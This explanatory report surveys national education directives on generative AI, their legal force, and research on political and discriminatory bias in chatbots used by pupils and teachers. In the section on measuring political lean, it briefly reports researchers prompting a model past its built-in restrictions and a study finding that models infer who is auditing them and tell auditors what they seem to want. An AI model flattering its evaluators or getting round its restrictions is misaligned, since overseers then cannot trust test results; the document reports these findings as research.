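# Concerns about generative AI in national education directives: bias, privacy, access and overdependence

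## What the directives are and how generative AI is used in education

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in reply to a request. It reached most classrooms through ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022, and education ministries began to publish rules and advice about it within months. Here, "directive" means any official statement by a national education authority on how people in schools or universities should use AI, whether binding or advisory. Ministries in different countries name much the same dangers, including biased answers, exposed personal data, unequal access and pupils who can no longer do the work without the tool. How far a ministry can address these dangers depends partly on how the software works and partly on whom the directive binds.

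### From prompt to answer

Tools that write text usually run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing. The National AI in Schools Taskforce's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2023) describes generative AI as effective at recognising and emulating patterns.

The prompt is whatever a user types, pastes or uploads. The software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. The model then calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets the probability e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software picks one token, usually at random according to these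 probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the answer.

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 5, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At 0.5, the probability of the first rises to about 98%. Because the model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, two pupils who type the same question can get different answers. A developer can make a tool more or less predictable by changing the temperature, without retraining the model.

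The scores come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in the training text. They then reward answers that people or other models rate as good, which turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Current chatbots also search the web and write out intermediate steps before they reply, and both improve accuracy. But they still produce the answer token by token, and its fluency is not evidence that it is true. Most tools run on the provider's computers, so anything a teacher includes in a prompt, such as a pupil's essay, leaves the school.

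### Chatbots and education products

Companies make general-purpose chatbots for the public. Education products often use the same kind of model but differ in what the supplier builds around it, such as filters, activity logs, accounts that the school controls, and standing instructions that go in with every prompt.

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for England, is unusually specific about what an educational product should add to a general-purpose chatbot. If a fourteen-year-old pastes in a quadratic equation, a general-purpose chatbot on its ordinary settings will solve it and show the working. A product that meets the English standards should ask the pupil to try a first step, offer hints, and show the full solution only after a real attempt. It should log the prompt and the response, and report to teachers how often pupils ask it to do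 the thinking for them. If the pupil types something suggesting a risk of harm, the product should alert a member of staff whose contact details the school entered at set-up. Its content filter has to work throughout the conversation, including for other languages and common misspellings.

The department expects this of suppliers, but its expectations are not evidence that any product on sale meets them. The two kinds of tool also overlap, since companies that make general-purpose chatbots sell accounts to schools, and some offer a study mode that holds back the answer.

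The available figures suggest that teachers mostly use general-purpose AI tools. In *Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed* (2026), the Lithuanian Ministry of Education, Science and Sport reported a survey in which about 68% of teachers used AI for their work. ChatGPT was the most popular tool at 95% (apparently of the teachers who use AI), followed by Google's Gemini at 27% and Microsoft's Copilot at 18%. Duolingo, a language-learning app and the only education product among the five tools named, was at 14%. Almost three in four of the teachers who use AI prepared lessons or documents with it, more than half used it in class, and almost a fifth checked homework and tests with it. An earlier OECD survey put AI use among Lithuanian teachers at 39% in 2024, but because the two surveys were separate, the difference is only a rough guide to how fast use has changed.

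*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites 2026 surveys of American teenagers and educators. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,017 teenagers. 70% said they used AI tools for schoolwork, and 35% said they did not understand their school's rules on it. In surveys by the polling firm Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 59% of educators reported using AI for school work and teaching, but only 18% had received any formal guidance from school administrators. These percentages do not distinguish occasional use from daily use, but they do show that AI use has spread faster than the rules on it. In Lithuania, only about 4% of schools had a policy on AI, and 65% saw a need for one.

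### How much force a directive has

The clearest example of a binding directive is the *Foundational Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence in Basic Education* (2026), which the Philippine Department of Education (DepEd) issued on 20 February 2026. Secretary Sonny Angara addressed the covering order to officials at every level and to the heads of public and private schools. He directed "strict compliance" and repealed or modified earlier departmental rules that conflict with the order. According to the Manila Bulletin's *DepEd sets AI rules for schools* (2026), the 49-page directive bans some kinds of AI outright and requires learners to disclose when and how they used AI. Angara justified the directive by saying that AI had outpaced the school system's ability to set "clear, unified, and enforceable policies".

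The United Arab Emirates reached a similar result with a document its ministry calls a manual. Gulf News, in *UAE sets strict new rules on generative AI in schools*, reported that any use outside the approved frameworks is subject to accountability under existing education regulations. Communicate Online's *UAE Bans AI Use for Students Under 13 in Schools* identifies the regulation as the one on student conduct. A breach therefore becomes an ordinary matter of school discipline, so the ministry did not need a new penalty.

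Australia's education ministers agreed in February 2023 that generative AI was a national priority, and published a national framework that October. The National AI in Schools Taskforce, with members from every state and territory and from the non-government school sectors, wrote its six principles and 25 guiding statements and described it as "aspirational in nature". The framework was meant to help the separate school systems align their existing work. Ministers promised a yearly review, and in June 2025 they endorsed the first, the Taskforce's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools*, which found the framework still adequate. The Taskforce was reviewing its own framework, so this finding carries less weight than an independent one would.

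Advisory guidance requires even less of schools. Denmark's National Agency for Education and Quality published seven recommendations for primary and lower secondary schools, which are summarised in *Denmark* (2025) by Eurydice, the European Union's information network on education systems. Under Danish law, each school's board approves teaching resources, and the recommendations do not change this. Lithuania's guidelines are meant to help schools write their own rules, but schools do not have to write any. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) also covers good practice, but the ministry has larger ambitions for it and ties classroom use to the national strategy of self-reliance in science and technology.

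A directive labelled as advice can be worded as a set of requirements. In September 2026 Russia's ministry issued "methodological recommendations". The summary in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* (2026) ("Critical thinking, safety, responsibility") lists teachers' duties, including checking every piece of AI material and telling parents that the school uses AI, as well as things pupils may not do. A Russian head teacher would probably be unwise to treat such a text as optional. The California Department of Education, by contrast, offers schools a model policy and states that "compliance is not mandatory".

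England's product standards for generative AI are mainly for the companies that sell to schools and colleges. The Department for Education first published them on 22 January 2025, and a year later added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance, although many items restate duties that suppliers already have under data protection, equality or online safety law. Schools and colleges in England must also comply with the Department's *Keeping children safe in education*, statutory guidance whose current version took effect on 1 September 2026. The online-safety charity SWGfL notes in *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* that this version refers schools to the product standards for what filtering and monitoring mean for generative AI tools. Schools therefore have a legal duty to review their filtering at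 least once every academic year, but the detail about chatbots is in a document written mainly for suppliers.

The United States government promotes AI in education through grants. On 22 July 2025 the U.S. Department of Education sent a letter to current and future holders of federal grants, confirming that they may spend grant money on AI-based teaching materials, tutoring and career advice. According to K-12 Dive, a trade publication, the letter's principles are that AI projects should be led by educators, ethical, accessible, transparent and compliant with federal privacy law. In April 2026 the department followed with a grant priority, set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026). The Secretary can attach this priority to a grant competition in one of three forms, which the notice for that competition specifies. If it is absolute, the department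 considers only applications that meet it. If it is a competitive preference, an application that meets it earns extra points or is chosen over one of comparable merit that does not. If it is invitational, the department declares an interest in such applications but gives them no advantage. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, describes the priority as "not a regulation, a mandate, or a new program", so it places no obligation on schools that do not apply for grants.

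These texts can influence schools even when they are not legally binding. Memon and colleagues point to legal research on "soft law", meaning guidance that nobody can enforce directly but that organisations follow anyway, often because they expect it to be enforced later. This sometimes happens, as when the US Department of Justice made voluntary technical standards for accessible websites binding under disability law. A cautious school may well follow a ministry's advice on chatbots because it expects the same.

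| Country and document | Issuer | Date | Force | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, Order 003 | DepEd | 20 February 2026 | Binding order | Education officials; heads of public and private schools |
| UAE, classroom AI manual | Ministry of Education | Reported February 2026 | Binding, through existing school regulations | Schools and their students |
| England, *Keeping children safe in education* | Department for Education | Current version 1 September 2026 | Statutory guidance | All schools and colleges |
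| England, product safety standards | Department for Education | 22 January 2025, updated 19 January 2026 | Product standard | Suppliers to schools and colleges |
| England, policy paper on generative AI | Department for Education | 29 March 2023, updated 12 August 2025 | Advisory statement of the government's position | Schools and colleges |
| Australia, national framework | Education ministers | October 2023, review endorsed June 2025 | National framework, "aspirational" | School leaders, teachers, parents, students, policy makers |
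| China, guide to generative AI | Ministry of Education | 2025 | Advisory guide | Primary and secondary schools |
| Denmark, seven recommendations | National Agency for Education and Quality | Reported 18 November 2025 | Advisory | Primary and lower secondary schools |
| Lithuania, guidelines | Ministry of Education, Science and Sport | Announced 16 January 2026 | Advisory | Schools |
| Russia, methodological recommendations | Ministry of Education | Reported 26 September 2026 | Advisory in name, worded partly as duties and bans | Teachers and pupils |
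| United States, letter to grant holders | Department of Education | 22 July 2025 | Guidance on permitted spending | Current and future grant holders |
| United States, AI priority | Department of Education | 13 April 2026, effective 13 May | Grant condition | Applicants for discretionary grants |

### Why universities mostly get advice

Only the two American documents in the table directly address universities. The letter of July 2025 covers higher education as well as schools, as Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025) reported. The priority of April 2026 goes further, allowing applicants to win funding to add AI courses to a university's general education or core curriculum, or to build AI into its teacher training. Neither document sets rules for how university students may use chatbots. England's policy paper, the Department for Education's *Generative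 artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), is for schools and colleges, with a focus on compulsory education, though the department adds that many of the considerations will also be relevant to other stages.

This is partly because ministries have more power over schools than over universities. In most countries a ministry can set a school's curriculum and instruct its head, whereas a university designs its own courses, marks its own exams and awards its own degrees. Law or long custom also leaves lecturers, rather than ministers, to decide whether to allow a tool.

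Students' age matters at least as much. Much of what makes the school rules binding is child protection law extended to AI. The English safeguarding guidance concerns people under 18, and the product standards draw on codes about children's data and on the duty of online services to keep harmful content from children. Most undergraduates are adults who can agree to a company's terms themselves, so those rules do not apply to them. A single rule would also fit universities badly. A computing department may want its students to write code with AI from the first week, while a language department has good reason to forbid the same tool. Data protection and equality law still bind universities, but a ministry's statement about AI adds little to those laws.

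### Counting concerns in American state guidance

In the United States, the states govern schools rather than the federal government, and most of them have now published their own guidance. These documents are not national directives, but they have been measured more thoroughly than any other set of this kind. Memon and colleagues at the University of Washington collected the latest guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico, which totaled 1,539 pages and ranged from two pages for Hawaii to 408 for Illinois.

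Two of the researchers read three documents, agreed on a list of 30 questions, nearly all yes-or-no ("Is equity of access mentioned?"), and then each coded all 36 documents alone. They agreed on 86.3% of the 1,080 answers. Because two people will often agree by chance, the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when agreement is perfect. Their kappa was 0.73, which by the usual convention is substantial. After settling their differences, they had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the answers. It disputed 145, and the researchers decided that it was right about 60 of them. One in eighteen of the settled answers had therefore been wrong, mostly because it is easy to miss a sentence in a long document.

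| Topic | Share of the 36 documents that mention it |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and governance | 97% |
| Algorithmic bias | 97% |
| Academic integrity | 97% |
| Equity of access | 86% |
| Students with disabilities | 75% |
| English language learners | 50% |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 50% |
| Rural or underserved districts | 42% |
| AI companion apps (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) | 22% |
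| Tribal or Indigenous communities | 14% |

The figure of 97% means 35 of the 36 documents, and for all three topics the exception is New Jersey's three-page document. The states did not reach this agreement separately. Twenty-nine of the documents cite FERPA, the federal law on student records, and 28 cite TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes model guidance for schools. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. A search for copied wording found 88 identical or nearly identical sentences. States also cite each other 61 times, though in only eight cases did one take something specific from another. A fair part of the agreement therefore comes from a shared law and a shared template, so 35 documents naming the same concern are not 35 independent judgments that the danger is serious.

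The researchers also tested whether states tend to write about the groups that are more common there, and mostly found no sign that they do. States that discuss rural districts are, if anything, less rural than those that do not (a median of 16.6% of the population against 28.1%), although with so few documents that difference could easily be chance. The exception was Native communities, which are mentioned by states with far higher Native enrolment.

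Twenty-two of the documents name their contributors, 565 people in all, most of whom work for schools, school districts or the state department of education. The contributors include teachers in 15 states and students in five. No state lists parents, although 83% of the documents address families or mention them as having a stake. Some states may have consulted parents without listing them, and 14 documents credit nobody. Still, this compares poorly with Australia, where the taskforce reports that it consulted students, unions and parent bodies. The American paper discloses that one of its researchers, Memon, helped to write Washington's guidance, which is among those that other states cite most.

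Counting mentions is a good way to find subjects that the documents omit. If only five of 36 documents refer to tribal communities, the other 31 offer no guidance specific to schools on reservations. Counting is a much worse way to judge how useful a mention is. Hawaii's two pages and Illinois's 408 each score one "yes" for privacy and one for bias. The coding does not record how much a state wrote about a subject or whether it gave any instructions, and it cannot show what happened afterwards in classrooms. Companion apps appear mostly in documents that states issued or revised in 2026, so a low count for them may only reflect the age of the documents.

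The main limitation of the count is that it covers only the topics in its list of 30 questions. None of them is about overdependence, political or cultural slant in a model's answers, the loss of human contact, or teachers' control over their own work. The table therefore doesn't show whether, or how much, the states discuss these topics.

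## Viewpoint bias in the answers students and teachers receive

A model shows viewpoint bias when its answers favour one side of a contested political, moral or cultural question. Directives often use "bias" to mean both this and discriminatory bias, which is worse treatment of some groups of learners. A model could have viewpoint bias without discriminatory bias, for example by giving every pupil the same one-sided account of immigration policy.

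### Where a lean comes from

A language model learns from its training text which arguments usually follow the name of a policy and which adjectives usually describe its supporters. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the American think tank Brookings, attributes much of the political lean in mainstream chatbots to training text from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia, which Elon Musk and others accuse of the same. Experiments show that training text can shift a model's positions. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2024) trained a model further on thousands of speeches by a right-wing group in the European Parliament and used prompts to get past its built-in restrictions, and its positions moved towards the group's. Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?* describes similar work by a researcher in New Zealand, who produced models that consistently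 scored left, right or centrist. He did not take this as evidence that companies bias their models deliberately.

Training on human ratings can magnify a small political bias among the raters. Developers typically show raters two answers, record which one they prefer, and train the model towards the preferred kind. In the standard mathematical treatment, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Training then multiplies the model's original odds of giving the preferred answer by e^(difference/β), where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose 60% of raters prefer summaries that favour a policy. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference is about 0.41. If β is 0.1, a common value in published work, training multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that wrote both kinds of summary equally often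 before training would then write the favoured kind about 98% of the time. Real training does not usually reach this theoretical limit, but the calculation explains why Brookings wants companies to recruit raters with a wider range of political views.

Developers also shape political answers deliberately. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also adds standing instructions to the same effect in its own app. Businesses that build products on Claude may drop these instructions and set the model up to reflect their own values. A school that buys an education product therefore depends on the supplier's instructions as well as the developer's.

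A chatbot's owner can quickly change its answers. In July 2025, a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day a new version named low birth rates instead. According to Brookings, The New York Times compared Grok's May and July versions and found that its answers to more than half of a set of political questions had moved to the right.

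In some countries, the law limits what chatbots can say. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require models to uphold "socialist core values" and not to challenge state authority. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude) the same questions. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, all three Chinese chatbots refused or changed the subject, while the American ones described the protests and the military crackdown. When asked about the differing views of June 1989, DeepSeek praised the Communist Party's development goals instead of answering. The American chatbots sometimes took a negative tone about China. The study was small and only one researcher classified the answers, but a flat refusal is easy to classify. Pupils will find such an omission harder to notice than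 a slanted sentence, because nothing in the answer shows what is missing.

Finally, the wording of a question can affect how biased the answer is. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its models stayed close to objective on neutral or mildly slanted versions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially those with liberal wording. Naming a party can also change a model's answer. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real motions from three countries' parliaments, then attributed the same motions to different parties and counted how often the votes changed. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, consistently shifted toward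 voting against motions when they were attributed to a right-wing party.

### Thirty summaries from one model

Suppose a teacher asks thirty pupils to summarise the debate over lowering the voting age to 16, each listing ten arguments. A balanced summary would have five on each side. The pupils all use the same chatbot, which gives an average of 6.5 arguments in favour, with a standard deviation of 1 because token selection is partly random. Across thirty summaries the random variation nearly cancels out, but the lean remains because every summary shares it, so the class average will be within about 0.2 of 6.5 most of the time.

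Now suppose each pupil uses a different source, and the sources' leans vary around balance with a standard deviation of 1.5. The summaries are more uneven than before, and some are worse than any the chatbot wrote. But they err in different directions, so the class average will usually be within about 0.3 of five. More importantly, the pupils will disagree when they compare notes. Pupils in the class with one chatbot will find thirty differently worded summaries that mostly leave out the same arguments, and they may well mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

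This only works if the sources lean in different directions. Thirty articles from the first page of search results may not, and *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) found bias in both. Pupils who type their own loaded questions into one chatbot will also get more varied answers, but each answer may lean towards what that pupil already thought.

A class that uses a single textbook also shares that book's slant, but a teacher can read the book before the lesson and a parent can object to a particular page. This kind of review is harder with a chatbot, because it writes a new text for every pupil and its developer can change the model between lessons.

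### What governments mean by the concern

Australia's framework comes closest to addressing the problem of the thirty summaries. Under clause 2.2, schools should use generative AI in ways that introduce people to "diverse ideas and perspectives" and don't strengthen existing biases. The National AI in Schools Taskforce also wants schools to teach pupils about the tools' potential biases, and vendors to make sure users broadly understand them. The aim is clearly balance, but the framework gives schools no test of whether a tool achieves it.

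The U.S. Department of Education's 2026 grant priority does not require AI used in schools to be politically balanced or to agree with the administration's views. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers what the federal government buys for itself, not what schools use. As Brookings describes it, the order limits federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", but it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. Brookings sees this as pressure to adopt conservative beliefs under the name of neutrality. The department cites the order in a footnote to the grant priority, but only for a passage about avoiding "over-prescription", which it uses to defend a flexible definition of AI literacy. One commenter on the draft priority wanted mandatory bias testing for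 models used in education. The department did not adopt this, replying that existing law and its 2025 guidance already dealt with many such concerns.

Russia's recommendations give priority to services built on Russian national models and to state education systems. The summary in Rossiyskaya Gazeta does not give a reason, though control over data could be part of it. Teachers must check AI material for factual accuracy, age suitability and conformity with the federal education standard and school programmes. The summary does not list balance among these checks. It suggests an exercise in which pupils look for a mistake in a chatbot's answer, which is useful practice in questioning AI answers but does not give them a second point of view.

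China's guide is the most explicit about values. It opens with a commitment to Xi Jinping Thought, and one of its principles is a "value-guided approach" under which the use of generative AI must be "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation". Education authorities are to keep a whitelist of tools that schools may use. The Chinese Ministry of Education also wants pupils to use AI critically, and warns against biased training data that could "marginalize the viewpoints of minority groups". That warning appears in a passage on lesson materials for remote areas and concerns regional and cultural diversity, not political disagreement, for which the 2023 rules would leave little room. The guide's main aim is therefore conformity with official values, with some cultural variety within them.

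All governments shape what schools teach, so it is normal for a ministry to check AI material against its curriculum. If the official account is one-sided, pupils can find that out from several independent sources, but probably not if they are limited to approved tools that are all under the same legal restrictions.

### How researchers measure a lean

The oldest way to measure a model's viewpoint bias is to give it a political questionnaire. Brookings gave seven chatbots the 62 statements of the Political Compass and the 16 questions of a Pew Research quiz, opening a new conversation for each question and collecting three answers to each. Most of the mainstream chatbots that answered scored left of centre. Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but Pew's quiz still classed it as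 an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes placed Grok on different sides, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what it will write for a pupil.

Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that such tests have their own biases and that forcing a model to pick from fixed answers is misleading. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that questionnaires partly measure a model's habit of inferring who is running the test and telling them what they seem to want to hear.

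Party-matching tests use questions tied to a real election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes how researchers in Denmark tested models in February and March 2026, including models from the families behind ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. The researchers had the models respond to statements from Danish candidate tests and plotted the answers on two scales, one for economic policy and one for personal freedom and authority. Every model was at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

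The researchers also created fictional voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The university's announcement gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. Liberal Alliance is a party of the economic right, so a chatbot's own answers to a questionnaire do not reliably predict which party it will recommend to someone else. A Dutch test in 2025 had a similar result. According to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*, chatbots recommended either the far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in more than half of the tests, often regardless of the user's preferences.

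The most extreme test of party bias used the 2026 American midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes how a research studio, Convovo, told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is fair, and few pupils would forbid a chatbot to hedge, but the result suggests that strong party leans can remain in current models under the cautious wording that users normally see.

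Swedish researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks of the kind people request, covering 107 political issues, and collected just over 148,000 texts, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Most of the models stayed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) measures the distance between each model's and each party's positions on a scale from −2 (completely disagree) to +2 (completely agree), averaged over 97 propositions. Claude's distance from the Social Democrats was 1.48, and its distance from both the Left Party and the right-wing Sweden Democrats was 1.72. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. A small distance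 also need not mean sympathy, because a model that gave every proposition a neutral zero would be closest to the party with the mildest positions.

Another method is to ask people to judge the answers. In the study behind Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations comparing anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, and saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the most neutral. However, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on only 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans. Agreement between rival partisans is better evidence than one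 researcher's quiz, but ratings measure how an answer looks, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. Readers also can't mark down an answer for omitting an argument they have never heard of. The models in the study are now several generations old.

AI companies mostly prefer to test for viewpoint bias with paired prompts. Anthropic's test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and another AI model judges whether both answers are equally thorough and helpful. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The judge was itself a Claude model, but favouritism is probably not the main problem, because it agreed with GPT-5's verdicts 92% of the time. Human judges in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But judges that agree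 can still miss the same faults. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Even-handedness scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for the newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is run by machine, tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. This is encouraging, but even 36 out of 36 would be compatible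 with a true failure rate of about 8%.

A high score on paired prompts also does not guarantee what Australia's clause 2.2 requires. A model passes if it argues equally well for whichever side the user names, so a pupil who requests only one side can still receive only that side. In 2025, Anthropic separately measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and the highest-scoring model, Opus 4.1, did so in only 46% of its answers. The paired-prompt test also uses single requests rather than conversations and covers mostly American issues, so it provides little evidence about how a model handles a Danish dispute over immigration or an Australian one over Indigenous land rights.

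OpenAI reported in 2025 that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, so the rate in a civics class could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. Brookings also complains that OpenAI did not publish enough for outsiders to repeat its test. Anthropic has released the prompts and grading instructions for its own test.

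### Whether a lean changes minds

A slanted summary does more harm if readers adopt its view. A team led by Hause Lin ran persuasion experiments before recent elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in Nature. *When chatbots become political advisers*, an article from the Polish news outlet XYZ, reports that chatbots were around four times as persuasive as traditional campaign videos, and more effective in Canada and Poland than in the United States. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims than models that supported centrists.

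These chatbots were campaigning for a candidate, though, whereas a homework tool with a slight lean is not designed to persuade anyone, so its effect per conversation is probably much smaller. Campaign videos also usually change few voters' minds, so an effect four times as large may still be small. But pupils may use a school-approved tool for years and take its summaries as fact, whereas voters know that a campaign video is partisan. Lin's experiments do not show which of these considerations matters more.

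None of these studies used school pupils. The persuasion experiments used voters, the American ratings came from the general public, and the Danish study used fictional voters. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults in Britain about using AI for political information. Pupils may be easier to influence because they know less about politics, or harder because a teacher discusses the answer with them afterwards. Nobody has compared a class using an education product on a contested topic with a class using mixed sources, which is the experiment that clause 2.2 most obviously calls for.

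### Whether a model can be neutral

OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Brookings calls true neutrality unattainable, citing Stanford researchers who argue that training text already contains political views, that users add their own, and that a moderate position is still a position. OpenAI's results give this some support, because even the reference answers the company wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score on its own objectivity scale. Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition and aims to treat opposing requests equally, which it can measure.

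Much of the disagreement is about which questions count as contested. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be accurate about everything. This approach works well for questions such as what the voting age should be. It also justifies telling a pupil plainly that human activity is warming the climate, since giving denial equal space would misinform. But someone has to decide where consensus ends, and that decision can be partisan. For example, Americans disagree about whether systemic racism is a finding of social science or an ideological claim, and the 2025 order treats it as ideology.

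The Stanford researchers suggest ways to approximate neutrality, such as declining political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, or labelling an answer as non-neutral. Declining is the easiest option for a company but the least useful for a school, because it gives a teacher who is preparing a debate no material. Presenting several viewpoints suits a lesson much better, but companies still design for adult customers who don't want a lecture. Anthropic, for example, has trained its models to believe that it is not their place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That is a sensible rule for a commercial assistant, but a good history teacher does nearly the opposite.

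Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers behind the American ratings study, points out that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. Until better tools exist, he argues, technology executives will decide which way their models lean. A ministry could reduce that power without deciding what is neutral by requiring suppliers to publish their standing instructions and run paired prompts on local issues in the language of instruction, separately scoring how often an answer mentions the other side. Neither Australia's framework nor the American grant priority requires any of this.

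## Discriminatory bias against groups of learners

A chatbot with no political lean can still serve some pupils worse than others. Sometimes the prompt names the pupil or says they are learning English, and the model changes its answer because its training text linked such details to particular judgments. In other cases, the model makes more mistakes with some people's writing even when the prompt doesn't identify the writer, so removing names doesn't prevent those mistakes.

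### Grading and feedback

In a study published in 2026, Mei Tan, Lena Phalen and Dorottya Demszky asked four language models for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. For each essay, they varied only what they told the models about the writer, such as race, gender, learning needs or motivation. When the description mentioned race, language or disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism, and sometimes treated the pupil as having limited ability.

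Few pupils or parents will complain about praise, so a school could use such a tool for years without noticing the bias. But a pupil who is told only that an essay is powerful doesn't learn that its second argument has no evidence. The study compared the language of the feedback and did not measure what pupils learned from it. The models it tested, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are well behind current ones.

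AI grading can be harsher on some groups than others even when the model has no information about the writer. In 2024 Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o score about 13,000 school essays that human raters had already marked from 1 to 6. GPT-4o scored most groups about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did, but Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower. If a school added 0.9 to every score to correct for this, Asian American pupils would still be about 0.2 points short.

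The cause is unclear. Human raters had given the Asian American pupils higher marks on average, so a model that rarely gives top marks would lower their scores more, as it would for any group with many strong essays. In that case the gap would be a side effect of harsh marking at the top, but the pupils would still lose marks because of it.

### Plans for a named pupil

Teachers also use AI to draft plans for pupils who disrupt lessons or need support. The prompts usually include the pupil's name, which can suggest race or sex. In 2025 Common Sense Media asked AI teaching assistants for behaviour plans using 50 names typical of white Americans and 50 typical of Black Americans. The plans for the Black-sounding names tended to be more punitive.

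A teacher who reads one of these plans will probably find it reasonable. Suppose a tool recommends removing the pupil from class in 30% of plans for one group and 20% for the other. A teacher who requests three plans a year can't see that difference, because any single recommendation could have appeared for either group. Someone can detect it only by requesting many plans and changing nothing but the pupil's name.

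### Detectors and second-language writers

Many detectors of AI-written work rely partly on how predictable a text is. A common measure is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gave each token. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gave every token 0.1, it is 10. AI text tends to score low because models write by choosing probable tokens. People writing in a second language often score low too, because they rely on common words and familiar phrases.

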